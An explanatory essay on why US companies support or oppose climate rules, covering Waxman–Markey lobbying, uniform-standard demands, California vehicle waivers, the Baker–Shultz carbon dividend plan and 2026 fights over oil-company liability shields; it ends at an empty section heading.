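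Foreign competition makes a company less likely to support a rule, though one with a large enough advantage still will. For a company to support a rule that one foreign rival doesn't have to follow, the rule must cost its domestic rival three times as much as it costs the company, instead of twice as much.

The aluminum producers Alcoa and Noranda took opposite sides on a national carbon limit in 2009. Making a ton of aluminum takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a $50 carbon price would add about $750 to the cost of that ton if all the power came from coal. Noranda's only smelter, in Missouri, bought its power from a utility that burned almost only coal. Producers sell aluminum at a world price, so Noranda could not have passed the cost on, and it threatened to move to Mexico. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that supplied nearly 70 percent of its smelting,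 and it was one of the limit's most vocal supporters.

Companies sometimes discover only after losing a political fight that a climate policy gives them an advantage over competitors. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the requirement burdened its competitors' older gas plants much more than it burdened Xcel. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 it joined a campaign for a stricter requirement.

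Kennard tested the idea on US companies' lobbying for the 2009 bill. She started with 8,216 publicly traded companies in 276 industries and counted one as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate rivals' costs, she measured the share of each company's competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. Companies whose rivals had estimated costs one standard deviation above the average were about 70 percent more likely to support the bill. Whether a company's own area relied on coal made little difference.

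Few companies supported the bill, so this is an increase from about 0.8 percent to 1.4 percent. Missing data also reduced the samples to 2,722 companies for coal reserves and 531 for coal power. Kennard warns that the results are only correlations, and a company's address may not show where it makes its products. The aluminum and Colorado cases are better evidence that companies act on such advantages, but they can't show how often companies do so.

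### The Waxman–Markey bill

The 2009 bill was the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman–Markey after its Democratic sponsors. It would have cut US emissions to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020 and about 80 percent below it by 2050, mainly through cap and trade. The House passed it 219 to 212 on June 26, 2009.

The bill's sponsors modeled it directly on a proposal from the US Climate Action Partnership, according to Kennard. The partnership's members included Alcoa, a founding member, as well as Duke Energy, BP and Caterpillar. These companies had very different stakes in a carbon price, and free permits were the main way to keep them together. The bill gave the electricity industry roughly a third of the permits free in the early years. Most of these went to local utilities, which had to use them for their customers' benefit. The formula for dividing the permits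 counted both past emissions and electricity sales, so companies with cleaner plants also received a share.

The bill would have given oil refiners only about 2 percent of the permits, although they would have needed permits for the fuel their customers burned. In August 2009, the American Petroleum Institute helped organize public rallies against the bill. But the oil industry was divided too. BP and ConocoPhillips belonged to the Climate Action Partnership but left, partly because of the bill's concessions to coal. Both produced a lot of natural gas, which competes with coal.

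*Electric utilities and American climate policy* (Kim, Urpelainen and Yang, 2015) linked lobbying reports to the fuels utilities used and found that expected winners and losers lobbied in different ways. Only 4.9 percent of the 1,655 utilities in the study lobbied individually on Waxman–Markey. Those that generated more power from gas or renewables were more likely to do so. Coal generation made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other fuels.

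Coal users lobbied mainly through trade associations. Kim and colleagues explain that coal users had a common interest in defeating the bill, while a company that expected to gain from it might want a particular provision for itself. Counting only the companies that lobbied under their own names would therefore understate coal's opposition.

The Senate never voted on Waxman–Markey. Democratic leaders gave up on it in the summer of 2010, a few votes short. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, by emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists several common explanations: the Democrats lost the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster after Senator Ted Kennedy died, President Obama gave priority to health care, and the conservative Tea Party movement grew.

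The differences between fuels also divided Democrats. Kennard recounts a meeting at which Joe Lieberman, who was working on a Senate version, sought the support of Evan Bayh of Indiana. Whenever Lieberman spoke, Bayh showed him a map of how much each state relied on coal. Utilities rewarded the Republican Lindsey Graham for joining Lieberman's effort, giving him $49,000 in the first three months of 2010 after giving him nothing the year before.

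### How much lobbying changed the bill's chances

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, the economists Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure the effect of this lobbying. They first had to work out which companies would have gained or lost. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, explains that they used a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen and the price of a bet shows how likely traders think it is.

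Suppose the market's estimate of the chance of a US cap-and-trade law rises from 40 to 50 percent, and a company's shares fall by 1 percent more than the overall market's movement would predict. At that rate, going from no chance of the law to certainty would cost the company about 10 percent of its value. This method doesn't rely on what companies say about their own interests.

Meng and Rode then compared the estimated gains and losses with lobbying spending and used a game-theoretic model to infer how much the spending mattered. They found that companies expecting gains spent more, but companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively. According to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, lobbying lowered the bill's chances of passing from 55 to 42 percent. Earlier research had put the worldwide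 climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion. Thirteen percent of that, about $60 billion, is Meng and Rode's estimate of the social cost of the lobbying.

By these figures, the bill would still have had a 45 percent chance of failing if nobody had lobbied. The estimate depends on the model, since nobody could observe what would have happened without lobbying.

Companies expected to lose from the climate bill were not always opponents. McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* lists American Electric Power, Duke and Ford among the biggest spenders on lobbying that stood to lose. But all three had publicly supported national emission limits by 2010, so they may have been lobbying for better terms. Chevron was expected to gain, although its trade association was fighting the bill.

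The spending figures are uncertain too. Companies reportedly spent more than $700 million on the bill, but lobbying reports list several issues without giving the amount spent on each. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024, updated 2026) therefore divides each report's total among its issues. By this method, publicly listed oil and gas companies spent only about $262 million on lobbying against climate policy in the 25 years to 2025. The $700 million probably includes a lot of spending on other issues.

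Meng and Rode suggest that the losers may have been better at coordinating, but their data could not test this. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest another possible explanation. If coal users did much of their lobbying through trade associations, a study of individual companies would miss some of that spending and overstate how effective their direct spending was.

The study also found that more free permits would have improved the bill's chances most if they had gone to companies in proportion to their expected losses. But in Kennard's model, making compliance cheaper for a high-cost company can take away its rival's reason to support the rule.

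She applies this to free permits, but the effect depends on how the government gives them out. If a coal company gets a fixed number, it can sell any it doesn't use, so each extra ton it emits still costs it $50 and its gas rival keeps its advantage. If the company gets more permits for every megawatt-hour it generates, the cost of burning coal falls and the gas company's advantage shrinks.

### Why divided industries still oppose together

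Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021) found in *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition* that most of the American companies and associations that have publicly opposed climate action are outside the highest-emitting industries, although competition between fuels might be expected to confine opposition to the dirtiest companies. They collected the membership of more than 80 public coalitions on climate policy, 27 of which opposed climate action. The coalitions had over 13,000 members in total.

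A company was much more likely to join a coalition opposing climate policy if it bought from heavy emitters or sold to them. In an example from Cory and colleagues, a carbon price raises the cost of making concrete, so makers of concrete pipe pay more for their material, and silica mines may sell less to concrete producers. The railroads and steelmakers in the Global Climate Coalition had similar links to coal.

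This is consistent with Kennard's model, which also predicts that companies will oppose a rule if it raises their rivals' costs about as much as their own. If all the pipe makers in a region buy similar concrete, none gains an advantage. Alcoa was unusual in having a source of clean power that its competitor lacked.

The opposing companies, associations and other groups accounted for 66 percent of US lobbying on climate policy. Some of them may have opposed one measure and lobbied for another, so the figure may include lobbying in favor of climate policy.

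Opponents also find it easier to agree than supporters do. Suppose a gas company would gain $20 million from a bill that gives the coal industry no free permits, but lose $10 million from one that gives it some. A coal company would lose $100 million from the first bill and gain $5 million from the second. Each company prefers no bill to the one its rival wants. They can work together to block both bills, while supporters of a bill would first have to agree on who gets the permits.

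Companies that own several kinds of plant have mixed interests, and trade associations have to speak for all their members. Leippold and colleagues found that utilities spent more than any other industry on lobbying for climate policy, and almost as much as oil and gas companies on lobbying against it. Companies dependent on coal and gas did more of the lobbying against, and those with a lot of nuclear power did more of the lobbying in favor. (The researchers mostly inferred a company's side from which party its executives gave money to, because lobbying reports rarely reveal it.)

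In this study, gas users are on coal's side, but Kim and colleagues counted them among the winners in 2009 and 2010. This may be partly because renewable power has since become much cheaper, so a strict climate policy now threatens gas as well.

InfluenceMap's *Utilities Lobbying to Slow Energy Transition in United States* (April 2022) rated 11 of the 25 largest investor-owned utilities as obstructing climate policy, 10 as mixed, and only 4 as broadly supportive: Exelon, PG&E, Edison International and Public Service Enterprise Group. Trade associations generally scored lower than the utilities they represented.

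### The power plant rules in 2026

In 2024 the Biden administration set emission limits that restricted existing coal plants and new gas plants unless their owners installed equipment to capture and store carbon dioxide. The most efficient type of new gas plant could run at no more than 40 percent of its capacity unless it met stricter limits. The National Mining Association, which represents coal producers, challenged the rule in court, as did the main associations of electric cooperatives and investor-owned utilities.

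A carbon price would have helped gas plants take business from coal, but this rule limited how much electricity new gas plants could sell. The cooperatives' association, NRECA, emphasized those plants when it called for "a full and complete repeal" in August 2026. One of its members, Oglethorpe Power in Georgia, was building two large gas plants, the first of which would cost $3.3 billion. Oglethorpe said its members would pay $150–300 million a year to replace the power the rule would keep the two plants from generating.

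On September 14, 2026, the EPA repealed most of the 2024 rule, including the carbon capture requirements, and proposed to repeal all remaining greenhouse gas limits on fossil fuel power plants. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the repeal. *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported ending the carbon capture requirements, but does not report its support for the rest of the repeal. The cooperatives had asked for repeal of the whole rule.

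This difference matters less than it seems, because the repealed requirements accounted for nearly all the cost. The EPA (2026) estimates that repealing them will save up to $310 billion, while repealing the remaining limits would save $370 million over 20 years. Even a utility that opposes the remaining limits therefore has little to gain from campaigning against them.

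## Why regulated companies ask for uniform rules

Companies that oppose strict regulation often still ask for some regulation, as long as it is national and applies to everyone. The Edison Electric Institute wanted the EPA to drop its carbon capture requirements for power plants, but it has consistently said the agency should have authority to regulate greenhouse gases. American carmakers have been asking for a single national standard since the 1960s.

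A regulated company can have at least three motives for requesting uniform rules. It may want to avoid the cost of meeting many different standards. It may already face a strict local rule and want its competitors to bear the same cost. Or it may want preemption, in which national law displaces state or local law, so that a weak national rule replaces strict local ones. Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart because the company asks for "one clear standard" in every case.

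### One product in three states

Suppose a company sells 100,000 heaters a year in each of three states. The strictest state's rule adds $10 to the cost of making a heater, the middle one $5 and the weakest $1. Each version of the heater also costs $3 million a year to design, certify and stock. In the second column of the table, the rules add ten times as much to the cost of each heater.

| Cost of compliance (millions of dollars a year) | Rules add $10, $5 and $1 | Rules add $100, $50 and $10 |
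|---|---|---|
| **A separate version for each state** | 10.6 | 25 |
| **The strict version everywhere** | 6 | 33 |
| **The weak version everywhere** | 3.3 | 6 |

A single strict rule is cheaper for a company than mixed rules when (*n* − 1) × *F* is greater than *X*, where *n* is the number of versions, *F* is the yearly cost of each version and *X* is the extra cost of selling the strict version where the law doesn't require it. In the first column, the company saves $6 million by dropping two versions and spends $1.4 million more making heaters. In the second column, it would spend $14 million more, so mixed rules are cheaper.

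Even in the first column, the company doesn't need a national law, because it can sell the strict version in all three states. It has reason to lobby for a strict national rule if no single heater can satisfy all the state rules, or if a rival that sells only in the weakest state can make its heaters for $9 less. In both columns, the company would save the most under a weak national rule that overrode the states. So a company's complaint about a patchwork of rules can be accurate without showing which national rule it wants.

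### What a treaty offered DuPont

In 1975, CFC makers began to face different rules in different states. Maxwell and Briscoe note that legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs. Oregon banned them in spray cans, and New York required warning labels.

DuPont's bigger problem was that American producers had lost world market share after the US aerosol ban. European producers probably didn't gain many of DuPont's customers, because CFCs were expensive to ship and companies made them near where they sold them. The American share fell mainly because the home market shrank. More American rules would have shrunk that market again, but a treaty would have limited European output too.

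DuPont also preferred the treaty because it was milder than the national rules the company expected. The Montreal Protocol did not preempt national law, so DuPont could only hope that an international agreement would satisfy the demand for action at home. Congress went on to tax CFCs and restrict HCFCs, and in early 1992 President Bush set an earlier end date for US production than the treaty then required.

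### The home state effect

A strict local rule can also change what a company wants from the national government. *The home state effect* (Meckling and Trachtman, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. In cost absorption, a company that has already paid to comply with a state rule has less left to pay under a national one. If a national rule required 30 percent clean power, a utility that already got 25 percent to satisfy its state would need only 5 more percentage points. In cost avoidance, a utility may side with its state government to stay on good terms with the officials who set its rates. This can happen before the state has passed any rule.

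They tested the idea on 159 large electric utilities that owned 97 percent of US generating capacity. Utilities are a hard test because most face no competition from other states, so they gain little from raising other companies' costs. The researchers scored each state on its renewable energy requirements, its energy efficiency policies and whether it had cap and trade. They then looked at which side each utility took in the lawsuit over the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on power plant emissions. Twenty-six utilities challenged the plan, 13 intervened to defend it and 120 stayed out.

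| State policy score | Opposed the plan in court | Supported the plan in court |
|---|---|---|
| **Below the median** | 27% | 4% |
| **Above the median** | 5% | 13% |

State policy seems to have reduced opposition more than it created support. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for each utility's coal plants, its clean power, and the state's politics. A 0.1-point higher policy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with 32 percent higher odds of a more favorable position. The result became statistically weaker when they also controlled for state characteristics such as income and wind potential.

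Meckling and Trachtman also looked at which public climate policy coalitions the utilities had joined. This time the state's politics mattered more than its policies, and a Democratic vote share 10 points higher went with 82 percent higher odds of a more favorable position. They suggest that utilities could calculate what the Clean Power Plan would cost them, since it gave easier targets to states that had acted early. But coalitions take positions on laws that haven't been written yet, so their members have to rely on other cues.

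Most utilities opposed clean power requirements at first, which suggests that state policies shaped the utilities' positions, though utilities could also have shaped the policies. California's PG&E, for example, opposed the state's renewable energy program in 2002 and became more supportive after complying with it.

Meckling and Trachtman also interviewed 11 people who worked in or near the industry. Several rejected the idea that utilities in strict states wanted a national law to free them from state rules. They expected that states could still set stricter rules than the national ones. Others said that utilities operating in several states wanted more consistency. Several also thought the home state effect had weakened since 2015, as cheaper wind and solar power made state requirements less important.

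### California's car standards

Carmakers compete across state lines, and California has had its own emission rules since the 1960s, when Los Angeles had some of the worst air in the country. According to the political scientist David Vogel, as summarized by Meckling and Trachtman, carmakers responded to California's rules by asking for national standards that would preempt state rules. Congress largely agreed in 1967 but let California keep setting stricter rules if the federal government granted it a waiver. Other states may now copy California's rules but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two standards. California has received more than 100 waivers, and 16 states have adopted some of its rules (Dow 2026, *Vehicle emissions fight score update*).

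Two standards can still be costly. California adopted the first limits on greenhouse gases from cars in 2004, and more than a dozen states followed. The limits applied to the average emissions of the cars a company sold, and companies originally had to meet them in each state separately. Under a limit of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, a company that averaged 230 grams in one state and 270 in another would break the rule in the second state. If it sold the same number of cars in each state and could average across both, it would comply.

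The carmakers sued, and the George W. Bush administration refused California a waiver. In May 2009 the Obama administration announced a settlement under which the federal government would set national standards for model years 2012 to 2016. By the end of that period, they would be about as strict as California's. California would treat cars that met the national standards as meeting its own, and the companies would drop their lawsuits. The carmakers got uniform rules, but they had little choice about accepting the deal, since General Motors and Chrysler depended on government loans.

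The industry split when the Trump administration set out to weaken the standards and revoke California's authority. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut the emissions of their new cars nationwide by 3.7 percent a year from 2022 to 2026. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the federal government in court against California. Both groups said they wanted one national standard, but they had different standards in mind. The agreement would cut emissions by about 17 percent over five years, compared with more than 20 percent under the Obama rules and 7 percent under the administration's final rule, which required cuts of 1.5 percent a year.

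California's next program required every new car sold in the state to be zero-emission by model year 2035. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief, and that Congress canceled the program's waiver in 2025. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel recent agency rules. Jones Day's *Active battle over the California Clean Air Act waiver continues* (2025) notes that 11 states sued the day President Trump signed this measure and two others that canceled waivers for trucks.

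Energy companies had also challenged California's electric car rules in court. They cared about how strict the rules were, because electric cars don't burn fuel. They don't make cars, so they cannot have been worried about designing several versions of one.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, one of them from 2009, and the federal government separately sued California. The government claims that the federal fuel economy law preempts California's limits on carbon dioxide and its electric car requirements (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). In September a federal judge, Beryl Howell, blocked the attempt to repeal the four waivers. Congress can use the Congressional Review Act only against rules, and the EPA stated in the waivers that they are not rules (DieselNet, 2026, *US judge blocks EPA effort to repeal California emission waivers*).

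The states' challenge to the 2025 repeal was still pending in September. California has meanwhile gone back to its earlier car standards. Washington, Vermont and Oregon have taken steps to stop enforcing some of the rules they had copied from California, according to Alston & Bird's *California Clean Vehicles Rules* (2026).

Truck makers had made a more explicit promise. In 2023 they agreed to meet California's truck standards even if the standards were challenged in court, and the state gave them more time to comply. After Congress canceled the waivers, four of the companies went to court to get out of the agreement, and in October 2025 they won a partial injunction. The loss of the waiver gave them a legal argument, but they had made the promise for a time when the state's authority was in doubt.

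### Repeal of the endangerment finding

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding for vehicles, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. It argues that the Clean Air Act covers local and regional pollution but not harm from global climate change. The EPA estimates that the repeal will save Americans $1.3 trillion, mostly through cheaper vehicles (Axios, *Five early conclusions from Trump's "endangerment" climate move*, 2026). The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, expects the repeal to cost up to several trillion dollars in fuel, illness and climate damage. The states' legal challenge was still pending in mid-November (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026).

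Almost all fossil fuel and car companies welcomed weaker vehicle standards. However, *Industry groups praise endangerment rollback, but they fret about lawsuits* (Chemnick, Cama and Lee, 2025) found that the same companies worried about losing federal regulation as a legal defense.

That defense comes from *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*. Several states had sued power companies over their emissions under federal common law, the body of law that federal judges develop case by case. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act had displaced such claims, because Congress had assigned the EPA to regulate these emissions. If the EPA has no such authority, the reason for blocking these lawsuits may disappear. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer who represents industry clients, told E&E News in *Killing EPA climate rule could backfire on industry* that companies feared losing "one of the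 best defenses" they had.

*EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission* (Engels, Kranz and Mergen, 2025) explains that a federal statute preempts state-law claims only if Congress intended it to, and that the 2011 ruling left that issue open. Oil companies sued under state law for climate damage argue that the Clean Air Act preempts the claims. A South Carolina judge dismissed Charleston's lawsuit partly because he considered emissions a federal matter, according to OPB's *Businesses face 'chaos' as EPA aims to repeal its authority* (2025). The preemption argument is harder to make while the federal government says it has no power to act.

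As early as 2022, the Edison Electric Institute urged the Supreme Court not to rule that the EPA lacked authority over greenhouse gases. Its legal director told Inside Climate News, in *Will Endangerment Finding Repeal Trigger New State Actions on Climate?*, that without that authority utilities would face "a patchwork of state regulations and lawsuits". The American Petroleum Institute also told the EPA that it believed the agency had this authority, according to *Big Business fears states' response* in The New York Times. Honda warned of "possible market fragmentation".

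This helps explain why the Petroleum Institute supported repealing the finding for vehicles but not for power plants and other stationary sources. Its members sell more fuel if car standards are weak, and federal authority over stationary sources might preserve some of their legal protection. The EPA has since proposed to repeal its findings for power plants as well, using the same legal theory. Utilities spend so little to meet the remaining power plant limits that the limits may be worth keeping as protection against lawsuits.

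The danger to companies is uncertain because the Clean Air Act is still law, and courts may decide that it blocks these lawsuits whatever the EPA thinks. Holmstead himself later said he did not want to "overstate the industry's concern" (Bracewell, 2026).

### Comparing the national rule with the local ones

A practical test of a company's motive is whether it supports a national rule as strict as the local rules being replaced. The companies in the 2009 settlement came close to meeting this test, although they were under heavy pressure. The four carmakers that made a deal with California in 2019 also came fairly close, but General Motors and Toyota did not. The utilities that defended the Clean Power Plan met the test, because they supported national limits without asking to be exempt from state ones.

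SEMA, a trade group for makers of specialty car parts, supported repealing the federal greenhouse gas standards and also wanted to prevent a patchwork of federal and state mandates, according to 12voltnews' *SEMA Urges EPA to Rescind Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2025). Without federal standards, the only way to avoid a patchwork would be for the states to have none either.

Most carmakers are harder to judge. Their main association told the EPA in 2025 that it wanted "reasonable, achievable standards" (Hartrick, 2025, *Testimony Before EPA*). But in June 2026 carmakers asked the court not to bring back the Biden-era standards, warning that they might have to restrict sales of gasoline cars to comply (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). They may be right that those standards are out of reach, and a company can reject a particular limit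 without opposing all limits. To pass the test, they would have to name a national standard that they could meet and that was still close to California's.

A company can also fail the test even though its complaint about mixed rules is genuine. In the second column of the heater example, mixed rules cost the company $19 million more than a weak national rule, but a strict national rule would cost it $8 million more than the mixed rules, so it would still oppose the strict rule.

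Whether a company would let states go further than the national rule also helps show why it wants that rule. A company that mainly wants its competitors to bear the same cost can accept a national floor, because the floor raises the costs of rivals in states with weaker rules. A company that wants to escape strict state rules needs a ceiling, and so does one that only wants to make a single version of its product, so the strictness of the ceiling each would accept helps distinguish them.

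## Carbon tax endorsements and the demand for legal immunity

Several oil companies once backed a deal in which they would accept a national carbon tax in return for protection from climate lawsuits. A carbon tax is a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide that a fuel will release.

### What an oil company could gain from a tax

A carbon tax is more predictable than cap and trade, because the government sets the price years in advance instead of leaving it to a permit market. That predictability is useful to the owner of an oil project that may run for 30 years. ExxonMobil told investors that it already assumed a carbon price of up to $80 a ton by 2040 in rich countries when it planned new projects.

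A carbon tax also hurts coal far more than oil. At $40 a metric ton of carbon dioxide, it would add about $70 to the price of a short ton of Wyoming coal, which sold for less than $15 at the mine in 2017. Oil companies that produce natural gas could sell more of it to power plants. If the tax replaced other climate rules, oil companies would no longer have to pay to comply with them.

A company gains from such a bargain when *G* + *R* + *W* is greater than *T*, where *G* is what it earns from coal's losses, *R* is what it saves when the government repeals other rules, *W* is the value of a waiver protecting it from lawsuits and *T* is what the tax costs it. Suppose *T* is $60 million a year, *G* is $15 million, *R* is $25 million and *W* is $30 million. The company gains $10 million with the waiver and loses $20 million without it.

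ExxonMobil first endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, when its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called it a better policy than cap and trade. Congress was about to take up a cap-and-trade bill, so the endorsement gave the company a respectable reason to oppose the measure most likely to pass. In 2015, the heads of six European oil companies, including BP, Shell and Total, wrote to the United Nations asking for carbon prices around the world, but ExxonMobil and Chevron did not sign the letter.

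### The Baker–Shultz plan

In February 2017 the Climate Leadership Council, a new group in Washington, published *The Conservative Case for Carbon Dividends*. Its eight authors included two former Republican secretaries of state, James Baker and George Shultz, and the economists Martin Feldstein and Gregory Mankiw.

| Term | What the 2017 plan proposed |
|---|---|
| **Tax** | $40 a ton at first, rising steadily |
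| **Dividend** | All the revenue goes back to residents in equal shares, about $2,000 in the first year for a family of four |
| **Border charge** | Importers pay for the carbon in goods from countries without a comparable carbon price, and exporters get a rebate |
| **Regulation** | Congress repeals the Clean Power Plan and phases out much of the EPA's authority over carbon dioxide |
| **Lawsuits** | Emitters no longer face federal or state tort liability, meaning claims for damages over harms such as nuisance |

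Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 0.0089 metric tons of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $40 a ton adds about 36 cents to the price of a gallon, or roughly 15 percent of the average American price in 2017. If a 10 percent price rise eventually cuts gasoline use by 3 percent, drivers would buy about 4.5 percent less, a drop an oil company could tolerate. A later version of the plan raised the tax by 5 percent a year above inflation. After ten years it would reach about $65 a ton, or 58 cents a gallon.

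A household would gain if its dividend were larger than the tax on everything it bought. At $40 a ton, a $2,000 dividend would cover the tax on 50 tons of emissions. A family that burned 1,000 gallons of gasoline a year would pay about $355 of the tax at the pump and the rest through electricity, heating and goods. The plan cited a Treasury analysis in which the poorest 70 percent of Americans would gain.

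ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Total became founding members of the council in June 2017, along with General Motors, several makers of consumer goods, and two large environmental organizations, the Nature Conservancy and Conservation International. ConocoPhillips joined later.

The council dropped the liability waiver in September 2019. It had published its plan before the current series of climate lawsuits began. By 2019, more than a dozen cities, counties and states had sued oil companies, and environmental groups were attacking the waiver as a gift to the defendants. A carbon tax would need Democratic votes, so the waiver was probably doing the plan more harm than good. The oil companies stayed in the council without the waiver, which suggests that it was not their only reason for joining. But they may also have stayed because membership was cheap and the tax was not close to passing.

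### The economists' case for the bargain

In January 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* published a statement in favor of a carbon tax. More than 3,500 economists eventually signed it, including over two dozen Nobel laureates and all the living former heads of the Federal Reserve. They endorsed a rising tax, a border charge, equal rebates and the replacement of less efficient regulations, but did not mention lawsuits.

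Supporters of a carbon tax mainly argue that it cuts emissions where doing so is cheapest. Suppose a factory can avoid a ton of emissions for $20 and a power company for $90. A rule aimed at power companies would cut that ton at a cost of $90. Under a tax of $40 per ton, the factory would make the cut for $20, and the power company would pay the tax rather than spend $90. The council claimed that its tax would cut emissions nearly twice as much as all the Obama administration's climate rules combined.

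The oil companies similarly argued that a single price would treat every source of emissions alike and let companies choose how to respond. They also objected to paying twice for the same ton of emissions, first to comply with a rule and then in tax.

The same objection could apply to lawsuits, but only in part. A company that pays tax on fuel it sells in 2025 can reasonably object if a court then charges it for the same fuel. But it paid no such tax on the fuel it sold in 1985, and the lawsuits are also about what companies told the public. A waiver limited to taxed emissions would have met the objection. The plan's waiver had no such limit, and its dividends would have gone to households, not to the towns suing to recover their costs.

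Some of the terms would also be easier for a later government to undo than others. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. If Congress did the same, American companies would no longer owe the tax, but the EPA would have to rewrite its rules from scratch, and the old lawsuits would already have ended.

### How hard the companies worked for a tax

In October 2018 ExxonMobil promised $1 million over two years to Americans for Carbon Dividends, a group that lobbied for the council's plan. The company was then spending about $11 million a year on federal lobbying, and it earned more than $20 billion that year. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who has introduced several carbon fee bills, has long complained that the oil companies endorsing the idea do nothing for it in Congress.

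ExxonMobil could endorse the tax at very little risk. In July 2018, the House of Representatives voted 229 to 180 for a resolution calling a carbon tax harmful to the economy. If a tax would cost a company $60 million a year and its endorsement makes the tax 0.1 percentage points more likely, the endorsement costs an expected $60,000 a year. A company that values the goodwill from endorsing the tax at more than that should endorse it, even if it hopes never to pay the tax.

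In 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, posed as recruiters and secretly recorded Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist and senior director in its Washington office. Speaking about the company's support for a carbon tax, he said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans and that the company more or less knew this, but "it gives us a talking point". McCoy and the chief executive, Darren Woods, both apologized. Woods said the remarks did not represent the company's position, which was still that carbon pricing was important. The Climate Leadership Council suspended ExxonMobil's membership that August.

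McCoy did not set the company's policy, and he had a reason to sound shrewd because he thought he was talking to someone who might offer him a job. But his account fits the small sums ExxonMobil spent, and it explains why the company could support a tax for 12 years without naming a bill it wanted Congress to pass.

BP's record is easier to judge because the company had to respond to an actual proposal. In November 2018, Washington State voted on a carbon fee that would start at $15 a ton, or about 13 cents a gallon of gasoline, well under half the rate BP had endorsed nationally. Opponents raised more than $31 million, most of it from oil companies, including about $13 million from BP. About 57 percent of voters rejected the fee. Shell, which also had a refinery in the state, was not among the main donors.

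BP said that it still wanted a carbon price but that this one was badly designed. The measure did differ from the national plan. It exempted some large emitters, including a coal plant that was due to close, left the state's other climate rules in place, and would have spent the money on environmental projects instead of returning it to households. In 2021 BP supported a state cap-and-trade law that gave refineries many of their permits free. BP therefore seems to have been willing to accept a carbon price only on terms that protected its refineries. It spent 13 times as much to defeat the earlier measure as ExxonMobil had pledged to promote the national plan.

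The American Petroleum Institute (API) endorsed carbon pricing in March 2021, two months after President Biden took office. It did not name a rate or choose between a tax and cap and trade, and it wanted the price to replace regulation. Later that year it opposed the methane fee, which became the first federal charge on a greenhouse gas from oil and gas production. Its opposition was consistent with the wording of its endorsement, since the fee came on top of methane rules, but the fee was also the only price on emissions that Congress was willing to pass.

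### Seeking the waiver alone

By 2026 the federal government had repealed most of the rules that the tax was supposed to replace. In the earlier example, a company that gets this repeal without accepting the tax would gain only $45 million a year from the rest of the bargain, while the tax would cost it $60 million. The company would do better to seek only the waiver.

In 2025, 16 Republican attorneys general proposed a "liability shield" for fossil fuel companies, modeled on a 2005 law that protects gun manufacturers. In January 2026 the API listed ending state climate lawsuits as one of its main goals for the year, according to *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday* by the Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns in support of the lawsuits.

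Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, both Republicans, introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act that April (H.R. 8330 in the House and S. 4340 in the Senate). Ninety Democratic members of Congress, cited in Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*, say the bill would preempt state climate actions and free fossil fuel companies from any climate liability. The campaign also threatens the newer "climate superfund" acts of Vermont and New York, which charge companies for damage from past emissions.

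Supporters of the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act regard the lawsuits as a hidden energy tax. *Rep. Harriet Hageman Talks About Her 'Stop Climate Shakedowns Act'* (Curtis, 2026), written for the conservative site Townhall, makes this case for the bill. If companies have to pay billions of dollars in damages, they will try to recover some of it from customers through price increases that voters never approved. A carbon tax would also raise prices, but it would do so openly and give the money back.

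Ten governors, the National Association of Counties and more than 390 groups oppose immunity. Richard Wiles, president of the Center for Climate Integrity, asked why the companies need it if the law is on their side, as they tell the courts. But even a company that expects to win has reason to want immunity. With an 80 percent chance of defeating a $10 billion claim, it still has an expected loss of $2 billion, and it has dozens of such cases to defend.

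The House Judiciary Committee scheduled the bill for consideration on September 16, 2026. Local officials and campaigners were still warning on November 10 that Congress might grant immunity before its newly elected members took their seats, according to Common Dreams' *Local Electeds, Groups Urge Democratic Leaders to Block Big Oil Immunity* (2026). They presumably appealed to Democratic leaders because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

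The industry's allies have had more success in the states, and a growing number have passed their own immunity laws. In August the American Legislative Exchange Council, the conservative group that BP supported until 2015, approved a model bill for other states to copy. Such a law can stop lawsuits in the courts of the state that passes it, but it doesn't protect a company from suits in other states, such as Colorado or Hawaii.

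### *Suncor v. Boulder County*

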